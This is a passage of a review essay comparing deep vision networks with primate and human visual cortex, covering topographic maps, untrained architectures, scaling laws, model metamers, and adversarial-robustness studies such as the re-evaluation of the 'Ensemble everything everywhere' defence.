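Two papers from 2026 extended these results to other features. *Self-organized MT Direction Maps Emerge from Spatiotemporal Contrastive Optimization* combined a spatial penalty with self-supervised learning from video. The network developed a map of motion directions with pinwheels, similar to the map in MT, a motion area in primates. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* found clusters selective for vision, hearing and language in a single model.

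Topography also offers an alternative to built-in pathways. In *A single computational objective drives specialization of streams in visual cortex*, Finzi, Margalit and colleagues compared networks with fMRI recordings of three human visual streams. A topographic network with one self-supervised objective predicted the streams' responses and layout better than networks trained on a separate task for each stream. Bakhtiari and colleagues' hard split may therefore be enough to produce separate streams, but not necessary.

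### Faces and objects in undivided networks

Some of this organisation appears even without branches or spatial penalties. In *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space*, Doshi and Konkle (2023) arranged the features of an already trained network on a smooth map. Regions selective for faces and scenes emerged, although the mapping could only sort the network's features and not alter them.

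Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, give the clearest evidence that a network doesn't need built-in branches to separate two tasks. They trained one network to recognise both faces and objects, leaving it free to share or divide its units, and it developed largely separate systems for the two tasks. Disabling the filters most important for faces impaired face recognition much more than object recognition, and disabling those most important for objects had the opposite effect. Networks trained on only one task did poorly on the other, which helps explain why sharing all the features would not have worked well.

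The two sets of labels still gave the network separate jobs. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* (2024) removed that distinction by studying a self-supervised network. This network also contained units selective for particular categories, and silencing different groups caused different recognition problems. When the researchers silenced face-selective units in the first five layers, the sixth layer's response to faces fell strongly relative to its response to other categories. The face units thus form a connected route through the network, much like a branch, although the architecture does not separate them from other units.

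Undivided networks still vary in how far they separate their functions. In *Brain-inspired wiring economics for artificial neural networks* (2025), a recurrent network for recognising human activities formed four distinct modules when training penalised connections, but not when it trained on the task alone. In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026), networks learned several tasks at once. A mild penalty on weights raised their median specialisation score from 0.38 to 0.44 in the second block of hidden weights and from 0.28 to 0.48 in the third, while the tasks continued to share computation in earlier layers.

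## How much of the match to visual cortex comes from architecture

The branched and topographic networks that resemble visual cortex all learned from images or video first, so their scores reflect both architecture and learning. Researchers can isolate the effect of architecture by testing networks with random weights.

### Networks that have learned nothing

Kazemian, Elmoznino and Bonner (2025), in *Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo*, built dozens of untrained networks in three designs: convolutional, transformer and fully connected. They widened the networks and measured how well each predicted the responses of monkey and human visual cortex to images. Widening improved the convolutional networks' predictions most. According to ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study*, the best of these networks came close to classic trained models.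 On the monkey data, some rivalled a trained AlexNet.

The improvement came from combining spatial compression, which pools neighbouring positions so that later layers have fewer of them, with channel expansion, which adds features at each remaining position. For example, a layer with 56 × 56 positions and 64 channels holds 200,704 numbers. A layer with 7 × 7 positions and 4,096 channels holds the same number, but it represents fewer places in much more detail.

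In an untrained network, each extra channel is a random combination of earlier features, and the linear encoding model gives more weight to the combinations that help predict brain responses. Extra channels provide more combinations to use in any design, so width alone can't explain why convolutional networks gained the most. Random combinations of small filters that repeat across the image seem to be more useful for this prediction than other kinds of random combinations.

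Because AlexNet is an old network, a tie with it does not show that untrained networks match trained networks in general. In a doctoral thesis, Farahat (2025) concluded more narrowly that sufficiently complex convolutional networks with random weights predict early visual cortex well but not late visual cortex. In *Structure as an inductive bias for brain–model alignment*, a commentary on Kazemian and colleagues' work, Wang and Ponce (2025) also claim only that structure helps explain the match.

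An untrained network can match early visual cortex better than a trained one. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) used representational similarity analysis to compare small convolutional networks with human fMRI. The untrained network matched V1 better than one that had reached 75% accuracy by standard training, and did so in all five repetitions of a control test. But its correlation with V1 was only 0.053. The trained network may also have been at a disadvantage because it was trained on tiny images and then tested on much larger ones. The method could not distinguish the two networks in IT, so it may be too insensitive to detect what training adds there.

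Searching through many designs can raise the score of random networks further. *Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment*, a 2025 workshop paper, describes an evolutionary search for convolutional designs that match the brain. The resulting networks scored higher than trained image classifiers, although their weights were random. However, the search selected designs by their brain scores, so it was a form of learning from brain data. A design chosen for other reasons might not score as well.

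### A little learning in a fixed design

Passi, Robinson and Bonner (2026), in *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy*, measured how much a small amount of learning adds. Each of the 11 layers in their network applies fixed striped filters, which already act as edge detectors, and then mixes the channels using weights that can change. In one version, these weights were random. In another, each layer in turn used the principal components of its own activity as weights, computed from 10,000 ImageNet photographs without labels or an error signal.

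The team then tested whether people could recognise what the last layer's channels responded to. Participants saw 24 images from one extreme of a channel's responses and chose which of two other groups of images these resembled. They were right 68% of the time for the random network and 87% for the one with learned mixing, compared with 96% for a conventional network trained on about a million labelled images (chance was 50%). When only the last layer learned, accuracy was 60%, so the benefit depended on learning at every stage.

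Learned mixing also improved the prediction of fMRI responses in the higher ventral stream, even with only 1,000 training images. Then training the network on labels improved the prediction further in the later layers. This two-stage training beat training on labels alone when both used 1,000 images, but not when both used 10,000.

### Trained networks with matched training

Architecture has much less influence on brain scores among trained networks. In *A large-scale examination of inductive biases*, Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024) compared networks that differed mainly in either architecture, training objective or "visual diet" (the images they had learned from). They measured how well each network predicted human fMRI responses. According to *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?*, convolutional networks and transformers did about equally well when their training was matched, while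 objective and diet had more influence than architecture.

This agrees with two earlier comparisons. *What can 5.17 billion regression fits tell us about artificial models* (2021) tested 72 networks on 16 regions of the human visual system and found that even leaving out convolution made very little difference. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* (2021) found that varied designs all predict human IT well once they are trained and fitted to the brain data. It recommends comparing untrained networks to find out what each design has built in.

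The results for trained and untrained networks are compatible. Suppose training raises a convolutional network's score for a brain area from 0.30 to 0.45, and a transformer's from 0.10 to 0.45. Architecture makes no difference to the trained scores, but the untrained convolutional network scores three times as high as the untrained transformer and already has two-thirds of its final score. Comparing trained networks measures whether an architecture limits the score a network can reach, while comparing untrained ones measures how much of that score the network gets without learning.

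### More data, less advantage for convolution

Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, tracked this change directly. They trained more than 600 networks from scratch on subsets of ImageNet and of EcoSet, a collection of everyday object categories. The subsets ranged from one image per category to the full datasets. They then used linear regression to predict recordings from primate V1, V2, V4 and IT, and compared the networks' classification errors with those of primates.

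ResNets and EfficientNets had fairly high neural scores before any training. Vision transformers and ConvNeXts started lower and needed more data before their scores began to rise. With enough training, all the designs reached similar scores. CORnet-S, which has recurrent connections, also did well with little data and lost its lead as the data increased.

Convolution alone doesn't explain the early advantage, because ConvNeXt is also a convolutional network and starts slowly. Depthwise filters don't explain ConvNeXt's slow start either, since EfficientNet also uses them. ConvNeXt borrows several other features from transformers, including a first layer that cuts the image into separate patches, but Gokce and Schrimpf did not vary these one at a time. They also used fully trained networks to choose which layer to compare with each brain area, so an untrained transformer might have scored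 higher at another layer.

Across all the networks, the neural score $S$ followed the curve

$$S = 0.48 - 0.55\,C^{-0.16}$$

where $C$ is the amount of computation used in training, in units of $10^{13}$ operations. Going from $10^{16}$ to $10^{19}$ operations raises the predicted score from 0.30 to 0.42, but another thousandfold increase raises it only to 0.46. The behavioural curve, $1 - 1.4\,C^{-0.06}$, has no such ceiling below 1 and goes from 0.08 to 0.39 to 0.60 over the same range. A network can therefore become more like primates in its mistakes while its match to their neurons hardly improves.

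Extra data helped more than extra size. Gokce and Schrimpf estimate that the best way to use ten times as much computation, for the overall neural and behavioural match, is to train a network about twice as large on about five times as many samples. The kind of image also mattered. Networks trained on scenes scored below the curve for those trained on general image collections, and training on handwritten digits barely changed the score.

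IT gained most from training and V1 least, as one would expect if architecture contributes relatively more in early areas. A study of transformers alone supports the idea that training contributes relatively more in later areas. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and DINOv3*, trained DINOv3 networks that varied in model, training and data. An earlier version, *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025), reports that the representations the networks learned last matched the areas of human cortex that expand most during development.

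Limited brain data may explain part of the ceiling. The V1 and V2 tests used only 315 texture images and about 100 neurons in each area. A follow-up, *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026), found that predictions keep improving as researchers fit them to more recorded responses, and that each doubling of the data adds roughly the same improvement. Different designs could therefore seem to converge partly because the tests can't distinguish between them.

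### Similar predictions from different features

Conwell and colleagues also found that networks with clearly different representations can predict the brain about equally well. Other measures do separate such networks. *Brain-like emergent properties in deep networks* (2024) measured 14 brain-like properties in each network instead of its ability to predict recordings. Networks clustered on these properties by architecture more than by training data or training method. The ResNets were close together, and near them were two networks built to resemble the brain, which also have ResNet-like designs.

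In *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences among digital twins of mouse V1. They trained eight types of twin, three times each, on the same video and neural recordings from three freely moving mice. Each twin processed five greyscale frames and predicted the neurons' activity in the next time step. The types differed only in their visual encoder, which reduced each frame to 108 numbers and passed them to a recurrent layer that had the same design in every twin.

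The researchers then froze the twins and trained linear classifiers on their internal activity. One sorted striped patterns into eight orientations, another detected a faint target, and a third identified the direction of moving dots. The table shows five of the eight encoders. The scores for contrast and motion are averages over several difficulty levels.

| Encoder | Prediction of neurons (correlation) | Orientation (chance 0.125) | Contrast (chance 0.5) | Motion (chance 0.5) |
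|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-block CNN | 0.527 | 0.776 | 0.908 | 0.557 |
| SqueezeNet | 0.533 | 0.614 | 0.906 | 0.562 |
| RegNet | 0.461 | 0.601 | 0.785 | 0.506 |
| AlexNet | 0.458 | 0.405 | 0.865 | 0.545 |
| ShuffleNet | 0.394 | 0.411 | 0.704 | 0.510 |

The first two encoders predict neurons almost equally well, but orientation is much easier to read from the first. RegNet and AlexNet are also nearly tied on prediction, yet RegNet is better on orientation and AlexNet is better on contrast and motion. A ranking by prediction alone would not show these differences.

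Prediction was still informative. Across the eight encoders, it had a correlation of 0.88 with the contrast score, 0.79 with orientation and 0.69 with motion, although the last was not statistically significant. Better predictors also spread their activity over more dimensions. Lima and colleagues measured this by how quickly the variance $\lambda_k$ falls from one principal component to the next:

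$$\lambda_k \propto k^{-\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, roughly the value in mouse V1, the 100th component has 1/10 of the variance of the 10th, and with $\alpha = 2$ it has 1/100. Variance fell faster across components in all the twins than in the mouse, but the twins that predicted better were closer to the mouse, with a correlation of −0.81 between $\alpha$ and prediction.

SqueezeNet's twin may still have orientation features despite the orientation result. The classifier used the encoder's output, before the recurrent layer that the twin uses to predict neural responses, and could detect only information that a weighted sum can extract. SqueezeNet's orientation scores also varied considerably between the three training runs. And since all eight encoders are convolutional, the experiment can't show how a transformer would differ. But it does show that a twin's accuracy alone doesn't establish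 which features it uses, so it was useful for Ding and colleagues to check their mouse images with a second architecture.

### Convolution and attention over time

fMRI is too slow to show whether two networks match different stages of the brain's response. Electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages on the scalp, follows the response within fractions of a second. *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* used EEG from ten people to compare six convolutional networks with two transformers. The encoding models learned from responses to 16,540 images. The test used 200 others, which each person had seen 80 times.

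The table shows the highest correlation between predicted and recorded EEG when the models could use all layers.

| Network | Design | Training | All positions | Class token only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolution | Labels | 0.670 | – |
| MoCo-v1 | Convolution (ResNet-50) | Self-supervised | 0.673 | – |
| CLIP-RN50 | Convolution (ResNet-50) | Captions | 0.659 | – |
| CLIP-ViT | Self-attention | Captions | 0.640 | 0.476 |
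| DINOv2 | Self-attention | Self-supervised | 0.656 | 0.477 |

Transformers would seem to match visual cortex far worse if the encoding model used only the class token, a transformer's summary vector. Nearly all of the gap disappears when the encoding model receives every patch, so the gap came mostly from the readout. Averaging the patches lowered the correlation almost as much as discarding them, with correlations of 0.478 and 0.505.

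These peaks came about 115 milliseconds after the image appeared, and the two designs differed more after that. In the convolutional networks, the match to EEG weakened in the deepest layers. In the transformers, deep blocks still matched the response after 200 milliseconds, and with all patches the match lasted until roughly 400 to 500 milliseconds.

The paper attributes the difference partly to classification, which rewards a network for discarding anything that doesn't help separate 1,000 classes. Its own controls count against this, because MoCo-v1 and CLIP-RN50 weren't trained to classify and their deepest layers weakened too. A more likely cause is that convolutional networks gradually reduce the number of positions, while the two transformers keep the same number of patches in every block. This would not explain everything, since CLIP-ViT matched the late response better than CLIP-RN50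 even with its class token alone. Comparing both designs with the same number of positions would help separate the effect of attention from that of spatial detail.

### Whether brains and networks change in the same way

Two systems might agree on single images but not on how one image differs from another. Kamitani (2026), in *Beyond Object-Level Alignment*, tested whether a change of image, such as from a hammer to a dog, corresponds to the same change in the brain and in a network.

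The test needs an independent description of the change. Kamitani took it from a third model, for example one that represents image captions as vectors, and subtracted the hammer's vector from the dog's to get a difference $\Delta$. One linear map, $\Phi_B$, predicts from $\Delta$ how brain activity should change. Another, $\Phi_M$, predicts how the network's activity should change. A third, $\eta$, translates brain activity into network activity. If both systems preserve the change, translating the predicted brain change should give the predicted network change. The score is

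$$\mathrm{NVS}_{\eta}=\frac{\text{mean of } \lVert \eta(\Phi_B(\Delta))-\Phi_M(\Delta)\rVert}{\text{the same mean after shuffling the image pairs}}$$

The final score averages this with the same calculation in the other direction, from network to brain. Perfect agreement gives 0 and shuffled pairs give 1.

An artificial example shows why the new score can be more informative than a single similarity score. Kamitani created a "brain" that represented five properties: horizontal position, vertical position, size, angle and colour. One model kept only the two positions, and another kept only size, angle and colour. Canonical correlation analysis, a standard measure based on matching directions in two systems, gave both models 0.99. The new score was 0.02 for the properties a model had kept and about 0.57 for those it had lost.

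The main experiment used fMRI from five people and three networks: AlexNet, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. Kamitani fitted the maps on 1,200 images and tested them on all 2,450 ordered pairs of 50 others. The analysis was settled using one participant's data before the other four were tested. Changes in visual properties such as brightness matched best between early visual cortex and shallow layers, while changes in meaning matched best between higher visual cortex and deep layers. Changes between animate and inanimate things had the best score, 0.39 (lower is better), and the next-best kind of change scored 0.52.

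These scores are hard to interpret because, in the artificial example, a model with no relation to the brain also scored about 0.57, well below the 1 expected from shuffled pairs. That value may not apply to real data, but it means 0.52 is not clearly a good score. The differences in score between kinds of change are more informative than how far each score is from 1.

The choice of the third model also limits which changes the test can detect. The headline scores are pooled, so they don't show whether convolution and self-attention preserve different changes. Comparing ResNet-50 with ViT-B/16 on each kind of change would test this directly, especially if both had the same training.

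## Where network and human features separate

Most of the comparisons so far used ordinary photographs. Researchers can look for differences more directly by making images that only a network, or only a person, can tell apart.

An adversarial example is an image with a slight, deliberate change that alters a network's label but not what a person sees. A model metamer is the reverse case, an artificial image that produces nearly the same activity in a network as a photograph does but may look completely different to a person.

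Suppose a network's response depends on a shape $s$ that people can see and a fine pattern $t$ that they can't:

$$r = s + 100\,t$$

Raising $t$ by 0.01 raises the response by 1, as much as a visible change in $s$ from 0 to 1, so the changed image is an adversarial example. Raising $s$ by 1 and lowering $t$ by 0.01 leaves $r$ unchanged, so the two images are metamers for the network although a person sees two different shapes. Removing $t$ from the formula would solve both problems, but a network can have metamers without adversarial examples of this kind. For example, invisible patterns would not affect a network that responded only to the upper half of the shape, but shapes that differed only in the lower half would be metamers for it.

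### Metamers that people can't recognise

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues made metamers for ten widely used vision networks. They started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the activity at one stage of the network matched the activity a photograph produced at that stage. The later stages depend only on that stage, so the network gives both images the same label. Participants sorted the metamers into 16 categories.

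Metamers from early stages looked much like the original photographs. For metamers from the last stages, people's recognition accuracy fell almost to chance, and many of the images looked like noise. Networks trained without labels gave similar results. Training on repainted images, which reduces texture bias, didn't make the metamers easier to recognize.

The usual comparisons with brains don't reveal this failure. Across 26 networks, how well a network predicted recordings from V1, V2, V4 or IT was not significantly related to how recognisable its metamers were to people. A network can therefore predict neural responses to photographs well without using most of what people use to recognise an object.

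Other networks usually couldn't recognise the late-stage metamers either, and those they did recognise were largely the ones that people recognised. Much of what a network ignores is therefore specific to that network. This fits Mahner and colleagues' finding that many of a network's dimensions have no close match in other networks.

Part of the problem comes from architecture. Many networks reduce the number of positions from layer to layer by skipping some. If a row of pixels alternates between 1 and 0, keeping every second value gives all ones or all zeros, depending on where the count starts. Later layers can't distinguish these fine stripes from a uniform white or black surface. Blurring the row first gives 0.5 everywhere, which is roughly the even gray a person sees when looking at fine stripes from far away.

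Feather and colleagues compared a version of AlexNet that blurs before downsampling with one whose first stage is fixed Gabor filters with added noise, modelled on V1. The two were equally resistant to adversarial examples, but the blurring network's metamers were much more recognisable to people. The gain was largest at intermediate stages, and metamers from the final stage hardly improved. So giving a network V1-like edge detectors isn't enough to give its later features the same invariances as human perception.

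Adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training images, made late-stage metamers more recognisable, while training with random changes of the same size did not. Even the best metamers were still harder to recognise than photographs. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones didn't have significantly more recognisable metamers (the correlation was 0.31).

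The metamer test can rule out a network as a model of human vision, but it can't establish that the network resembles human vision. A network that copied its input would pass, because it would discard no information. Researchers also can't make metamers for an individual person in the same way, because they would need to measure all the activity at some stage of that person's brain.

Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026), in *MAME*, developed a more direct way to measure human metamers. They changed photographs along directions taken from three layers of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and used people's answers to find how large each change had to be to be noticed. People were less sensitive to changes in the early layer's features than in the late layer's, which the team interprets as a weaker match in early processing.

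This seems to contradict Feather and colleagues, who found the largest discrepancies in late stages, but the two experiments tested different things. Feather and colleagues looked for differences that people notice and networks don't detect, while Kamao and colleagues measured how well people notice differences that a network does detect. Kamao and colleagues also changed texture statistics, which discard position, and asked people whether two images looked the same rather than what the images showed.

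### A classifier that receives several resolutions

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) presents a multi-resolution classifier designed to resist adversarial examples. Kulveit uses this classifier as the main example for the convergent abstraction hypothesis, and claims that a network forms human-like categories only if its architecture makes it recognise an object at coarse and fine resolutions together.

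The classifier works on the 32 × 32 pixel images of CIFAR-10 and of CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. It makes four copies of each image $x$, at resolutions $r$ of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels:

$$x_r = \mathrm{up}\big(\mathrm{down}_r(x)+\eta\big)+\eta'$$

Here $\mathrm{down}_r$ shrinks the image to $r \times r$ pixels, $\mathrm{up}$ enlarges it again, and $\eta$ and $\eta'$ are random noise. The classifier also shifts each copy by a few pixels and slightly alters its contrast and colour. A ResNet-152 receives the four copies together as 12 channels, three colour channels per copy. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took the idea from eye movements, which shift the image on the retina and change how blurred an object appears.

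The coarse copies should make it harder for a faint pattern to change the label. At $r=4$, each pixel is the average of an 8 × 8 block. If a noise-like pattern randomly raises or lowers each pixel in the block by 8 brightness levels, the average typically changes by only about 1 level. A uniform change across the block is kept in full, but people can see such changes more easily.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan also found that an image altered to fool a network's last layer hardly fools its intermediate layers. A simple classifier attached to one of these layers usually still gives the original label. They therefore combine the layers' predictions with a rule called CrossMax, which limits the influence of any one layer. In this example, an altered picture of a dog has fooled layer C.

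| | Dog | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 3 | 1 |
| Layer B | 3 | 0 |
| Layer C | 0 | 12 |
| Ordinary average | 2 | 4.3 |
| CrossMax | 0 | −2 |

The average gives "car" because one layer is extremely confident. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, which leaves (0, −2), (0, −3) and (−12, 0). It then subtracts from each class the highest score that any layer gives it, which is zero for both classes here. Finally, it takes the middle score for each class, and "dog" wins by 0 to −2. (For voting between layers, the actual classifier uses the third-highest score instead of the middle one.)

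Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still labels correctly after an attack has searched for the most damaging changes within a limit. Here, each pixel value could change by at most 8/255, or about 3% of the full range. The table shows Fort and Lakshminarayanan's results without adversarial training.

| Version of the ResNet-152 classifier | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
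| Four resolutions with noise and shifts | 41% | 25% |
| The same, with voting between layers | 53% | 46% |
| Voting between three such classifiers | 72% | 48% |

The best earlier methods, which used adversarial training, had reached 74% and 43%. Most of the new figures came from only 128 test images, and the two best CIFAR-100 figures came from 512.

People could also interpret many of the changes that altered the classifier's labels. An added edge divided a pear into two apples, and a white cloud became the snow on a mountain. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan adjusted a plain grey image towards a class, the classifier produced a recognisable picture, whereas a standard network produced something like noise. But in the pear and cloud examples, pixel values could change by up to half the full range, 16 times the limit in the accuracy test. These examples therefore don't show that people can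 make sense of the classifier's mistakes under small changes.

### The re-evaluation and Fort's reply

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, tested the released version of the classifier more thoroughly. In their corrected results from February 2025, measured on 100 test images, robust accuracy fell from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100.

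The original test searched for damaging changes by following the slope of the network's loss. The classifier's randomness and its voting rule make that slope a poor guide, a problem known as gradient masking. Zhang and colleagues checked the test on a modified classifier for which they knew every image had a damaging change nearby. The test found one in only 60% of cases. So the original figures partly measured how hard the classifier's mistakes were to find, not only how rare they were.

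The first version of the re-evaluation understated robust accuracy, putting it near zero. Fort found that a programming error had let the changes accumulate over successive rounds to as much as 20 times the limit, and Zhang's team acknowledged and corrected the error. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) reports a preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version that uses all 54 layers. That is higher than 14%, but Fort gives no exact figure, and describing the defence as showing "some vulnerability" is a clearly weaker claim than the 48% in the original paper.

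Fort also argues that some of these changes shouldn't count as mistakes. At a lecture, Fort showed two images whose classifier labels had changed, one from house to road and the other from sea to mountain. Most of the audience, choosing from a short list of classes, agreed with the new labels. If a change makes a house look like a road to people, the label "road" matches what they see.

However, two images and a short list of answers are weak support for that. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that people's agreement with networks depended on the choice of images and the answers offered. When the researchers controlled for such factors, agreement dropped to near chance. Zhang and colleagues found that some of the changes from their own test were clearly interpretable, such as one that turned a cat into a dog, but others were not.

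### Testing the scale claim

None of the published comparisons isolates the effect of resolution. The classifier without voting reached 41% and 25%, but it combined several resolutions with noise, shifts and changes of contrast and colour. Fort and Lakshminarayanan give no result for a classifier with the same noise and shifts at a single resolution. The figures also come from the kind of test that Zhang and colleagues found unreliable for this design.

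A scale constraint alone does not make a network robust. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that robustness also depended on training with a small learning rate, which sets how much the weights change at each step. With a larger rate, the same design could learn to classify ordinary images well but remain easy to fool.

There is also evidence that a network can produce recognisable images without a change to its architecture. Fort and Lakshminarayanan generated pictures from the caption-trained network CLIP, which they left unaltered. In one example, they adjusted an image to match a caption about the University of Cambridge. Adjusting single pixels gave noise. Adding random noise and shifts produced recognisable shapes of buildings, and building the image from coarse and fine patterns together gave a complete picture. The scale constraint applied only to how the image was built, so CLIP must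 already have had features that people can recognise, though single-pixel adjustments didn't bring them out. This example separates the effect of resolution from that of noise and shifts, but it concerns generating pictures, not learning categories.

Adversarial training and randomised smoothing both give interpretable changes in networks of standard design. Randomised smoothing trains a network on noisy images, then classifies each test image by a vote over many noisy copies of it. Like Fort and Lakshminarayanan's classifier, it uses noise and voting, but it needs only one resolution. Noise might therefore account for some of the interpretability that Kulveit attributes to scale.

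Interpretable changes also don't prove that a network's categories are like ours. Zhang and colleagues point out that robust networks often have interpretable gradients, meaning that the pixel changes that most affect a label make sense to people. Interpretable gradients don't guarantee robustness, though. The multi-resolution classifier and an earlier defence called ME-Net both had them but had little robustness.

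A weaker version of the claim may still be right. Feather and colleagues' blurring AlexNet differs from the original mainly in how it reduces resolution, and this change made its intermediate features noticeably more human-like. This is better evidence for an effect of scale than the multi-resolution classifier provides, but it comes from a different constraint and hardly extends to the final stage, where a network forms its categories.

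### How stable neurons and people are

All these tests take human vision as the standard, on the assumption that small changes don't affect it. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, checked this assumption for neurons in macaque IT. They fitted an adversarially trained network to recordings from 21 sites, used it to predict which small changes would affect each site most, and showed the resulting pictures to the monkey. They repeated this over six days, improving the model each time. Their measure of sensitivity was

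$$\tilde{s}(\epsilon)=\frac{1}{\sigma}\;\underset{x}{\mathrm{mean}}\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\big|\,r(x+\delta)-r(x)\,\big|$$

where $r(x)$ is the response to picture $x$, $\delta$ is the change to the picture and $\sigma$ is how much the response normally varies between photographs. If a site's rate normally varies by 40 spikes per second and a small change shifts it by 20, the sensitivity is 0.5. The size of a change, $\lVert\delta\rVert$, is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Turning one black pixel white has a size of 1.73, and two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130.

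The IT sites were about ten times less sensitive than units near the end of a standard ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than the units of two adversarially trained networks. The neurons may be even more sensitive than measured, because the researchers had complete access to the networks but only an approximate model of the neurons.

A change with an average size of 4 was enough to make a site respond as strongly to pictures from its least preferred category as to pictures from its favourite. The altered pictures usually didn't resemble the favourite category. A neuron that seems to prefer dogs across thousands of photographs can therefore respond as strongly to a barely altered picture of something else. This is a problem for any comparison that matches neurons with network units by their preferred images.

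Guo and colleagues called it a paradox that perception seems stable even though the neurons behind it are so sensitive. In *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022) argue that there is no paradox, because the brain doesn't identify an object's category from single neurons. If 300 neurons are equally active, doubling the firing rate of one raises their total activity by only a third of a percent. They conclude that the sensitivity of single neurons doesn't show whether perception as a whole is stable. However, they assume that the altered pictures didn't fool the monkey, and Guo and colleagues didn't test what it perceived.

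In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) altered pictures of animals using several ResNet-50s that differed only in adversarial training. Participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of nine categories. Changes designed with the standard network had almost no effect on their choices. Changes of size 30 designed with an adversarially trained network led them to choose a different category about 90% of the time. When the researchers aimed for a particular category, participants chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

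In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) used much smaller changes and no time limit. They showed people two altered versions of the same picture, such as an omelette, and asked which looked more like a cat. With the smallest changes, people chose the version the networks favoured 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A network not used to design the changes chose that version 85% of the time.

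The table gives the size of the changes as a share of the full range of pixel values, so that the three experiments can be compared. The first two figures are root-mean-square averages over the picture, and the third is the maximum change to any pixel value.

| Experiment | Size of change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, macaque IT | 1.0% | Disliked pictures drove neurons as strongly as preferred ones |
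| Gaziv and colleagues, people naming a category | 7.7% | About 90% no longer gave the original category |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, people choosing between two versions | 0.8% | 52% of choices followed the networks |

People respond to small changes, but only barely when the changes are very faint. Veerabadran and colleagues' participants made few mistakes when they only had to name what a picture showed, even with changes of up to 6% of the range.

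The larger effect in Gaziv and colleagues' experiment may reflect accurate perception rather than a flaw in human vision. If a network adds dog-like features to a picture of a crab, a person who answers "dog" may be describing the picture correctly. Guo and colleagues had noted that with changes above about size 20, anyone can fool people by pasting a picture of another object into the image. But Gaziv and colleagues showed that blending in a photograph of the intended category had no effect at the same size, so the network's changes were unusually efficient. Their result is better evidence that people and adversarially trained networks share features than that people make the same mistakes as standard networks. It also shows that training can bring a network closer to human perception without any change in architecture, although people still needed changes about twice as large as the network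 did.

Veerabadran and colleagues also compared a convolutional network with a self-attention network trained on the same data, with nearly identical ImageNet accuracy. Image changes designed with the convolutional network biased people in the predicted direction by 1.5 percentage points, and those designed with the self-attention network did so by 2.5 points, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. When people chose directly between the two networks' versions of a picture, they more often picked the self-attention network's as closer to the intended category. Its changes followed the edges in the original picture more closely, which may explain the preference. Architecture therefore seems to affect how well a network's features match people's, but a network doesn't need convolution to share some of people's sensitivities.

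### Increasingly abstract tasks

Metamers and adversarial examples test whether networks ignore the same details as people when recognising objects. People can also group images by properties that have little to do with the objects in them, such as how regular a shape is. In *Artificial Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum Toward Human Abstraction*, Li, Henderson and colleagues (2025) compared more than 200 trained networks with macaques, American adults and children, and adults from the Tsimane, an indigenous people of the Bolivian Amazon.

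The networks, monkeys and human groups all did matching tasks, in which the participant sees a sample and picks the image that goes with it. The tasks covered similarity of appearance and meaning, the regularity of shapes, and relations between items. As the tasks became more abstract, the networks' and monkeys' choices moved further from those of human adults. Representational similarity analysis still found structure that the networks shared with every human group.

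Li and colleagues suggest that networks that don't behave like human adults may resemble earlier stages of development or evolution, rather than being fundamentally different. Research on monkeys gives this some support. Wang reports in *Visual Categorization* that monkeys can learn many rules for sorting pictures, such as animate versus inanimate, and apply them to new pictures, but fail with culturally defined categories. They behave more like networks trained only on images than like humans.

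Monkeys and networks could both differ from human adults without relying on the same features. Similar mistakes on the same trials would be stronger evidence for a continuum from monkeys to human adults than a similar decline from task to task, but the published abstracts give no figures for either. The effect of network size also makes a single scale less plausible. A second abstract from the same team, *Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum Toward Human Abstraction* (2025), reports that larger networks sometimes did better with geometry and relations, but that greater size could also make their grouping of images by meaning less like people's.
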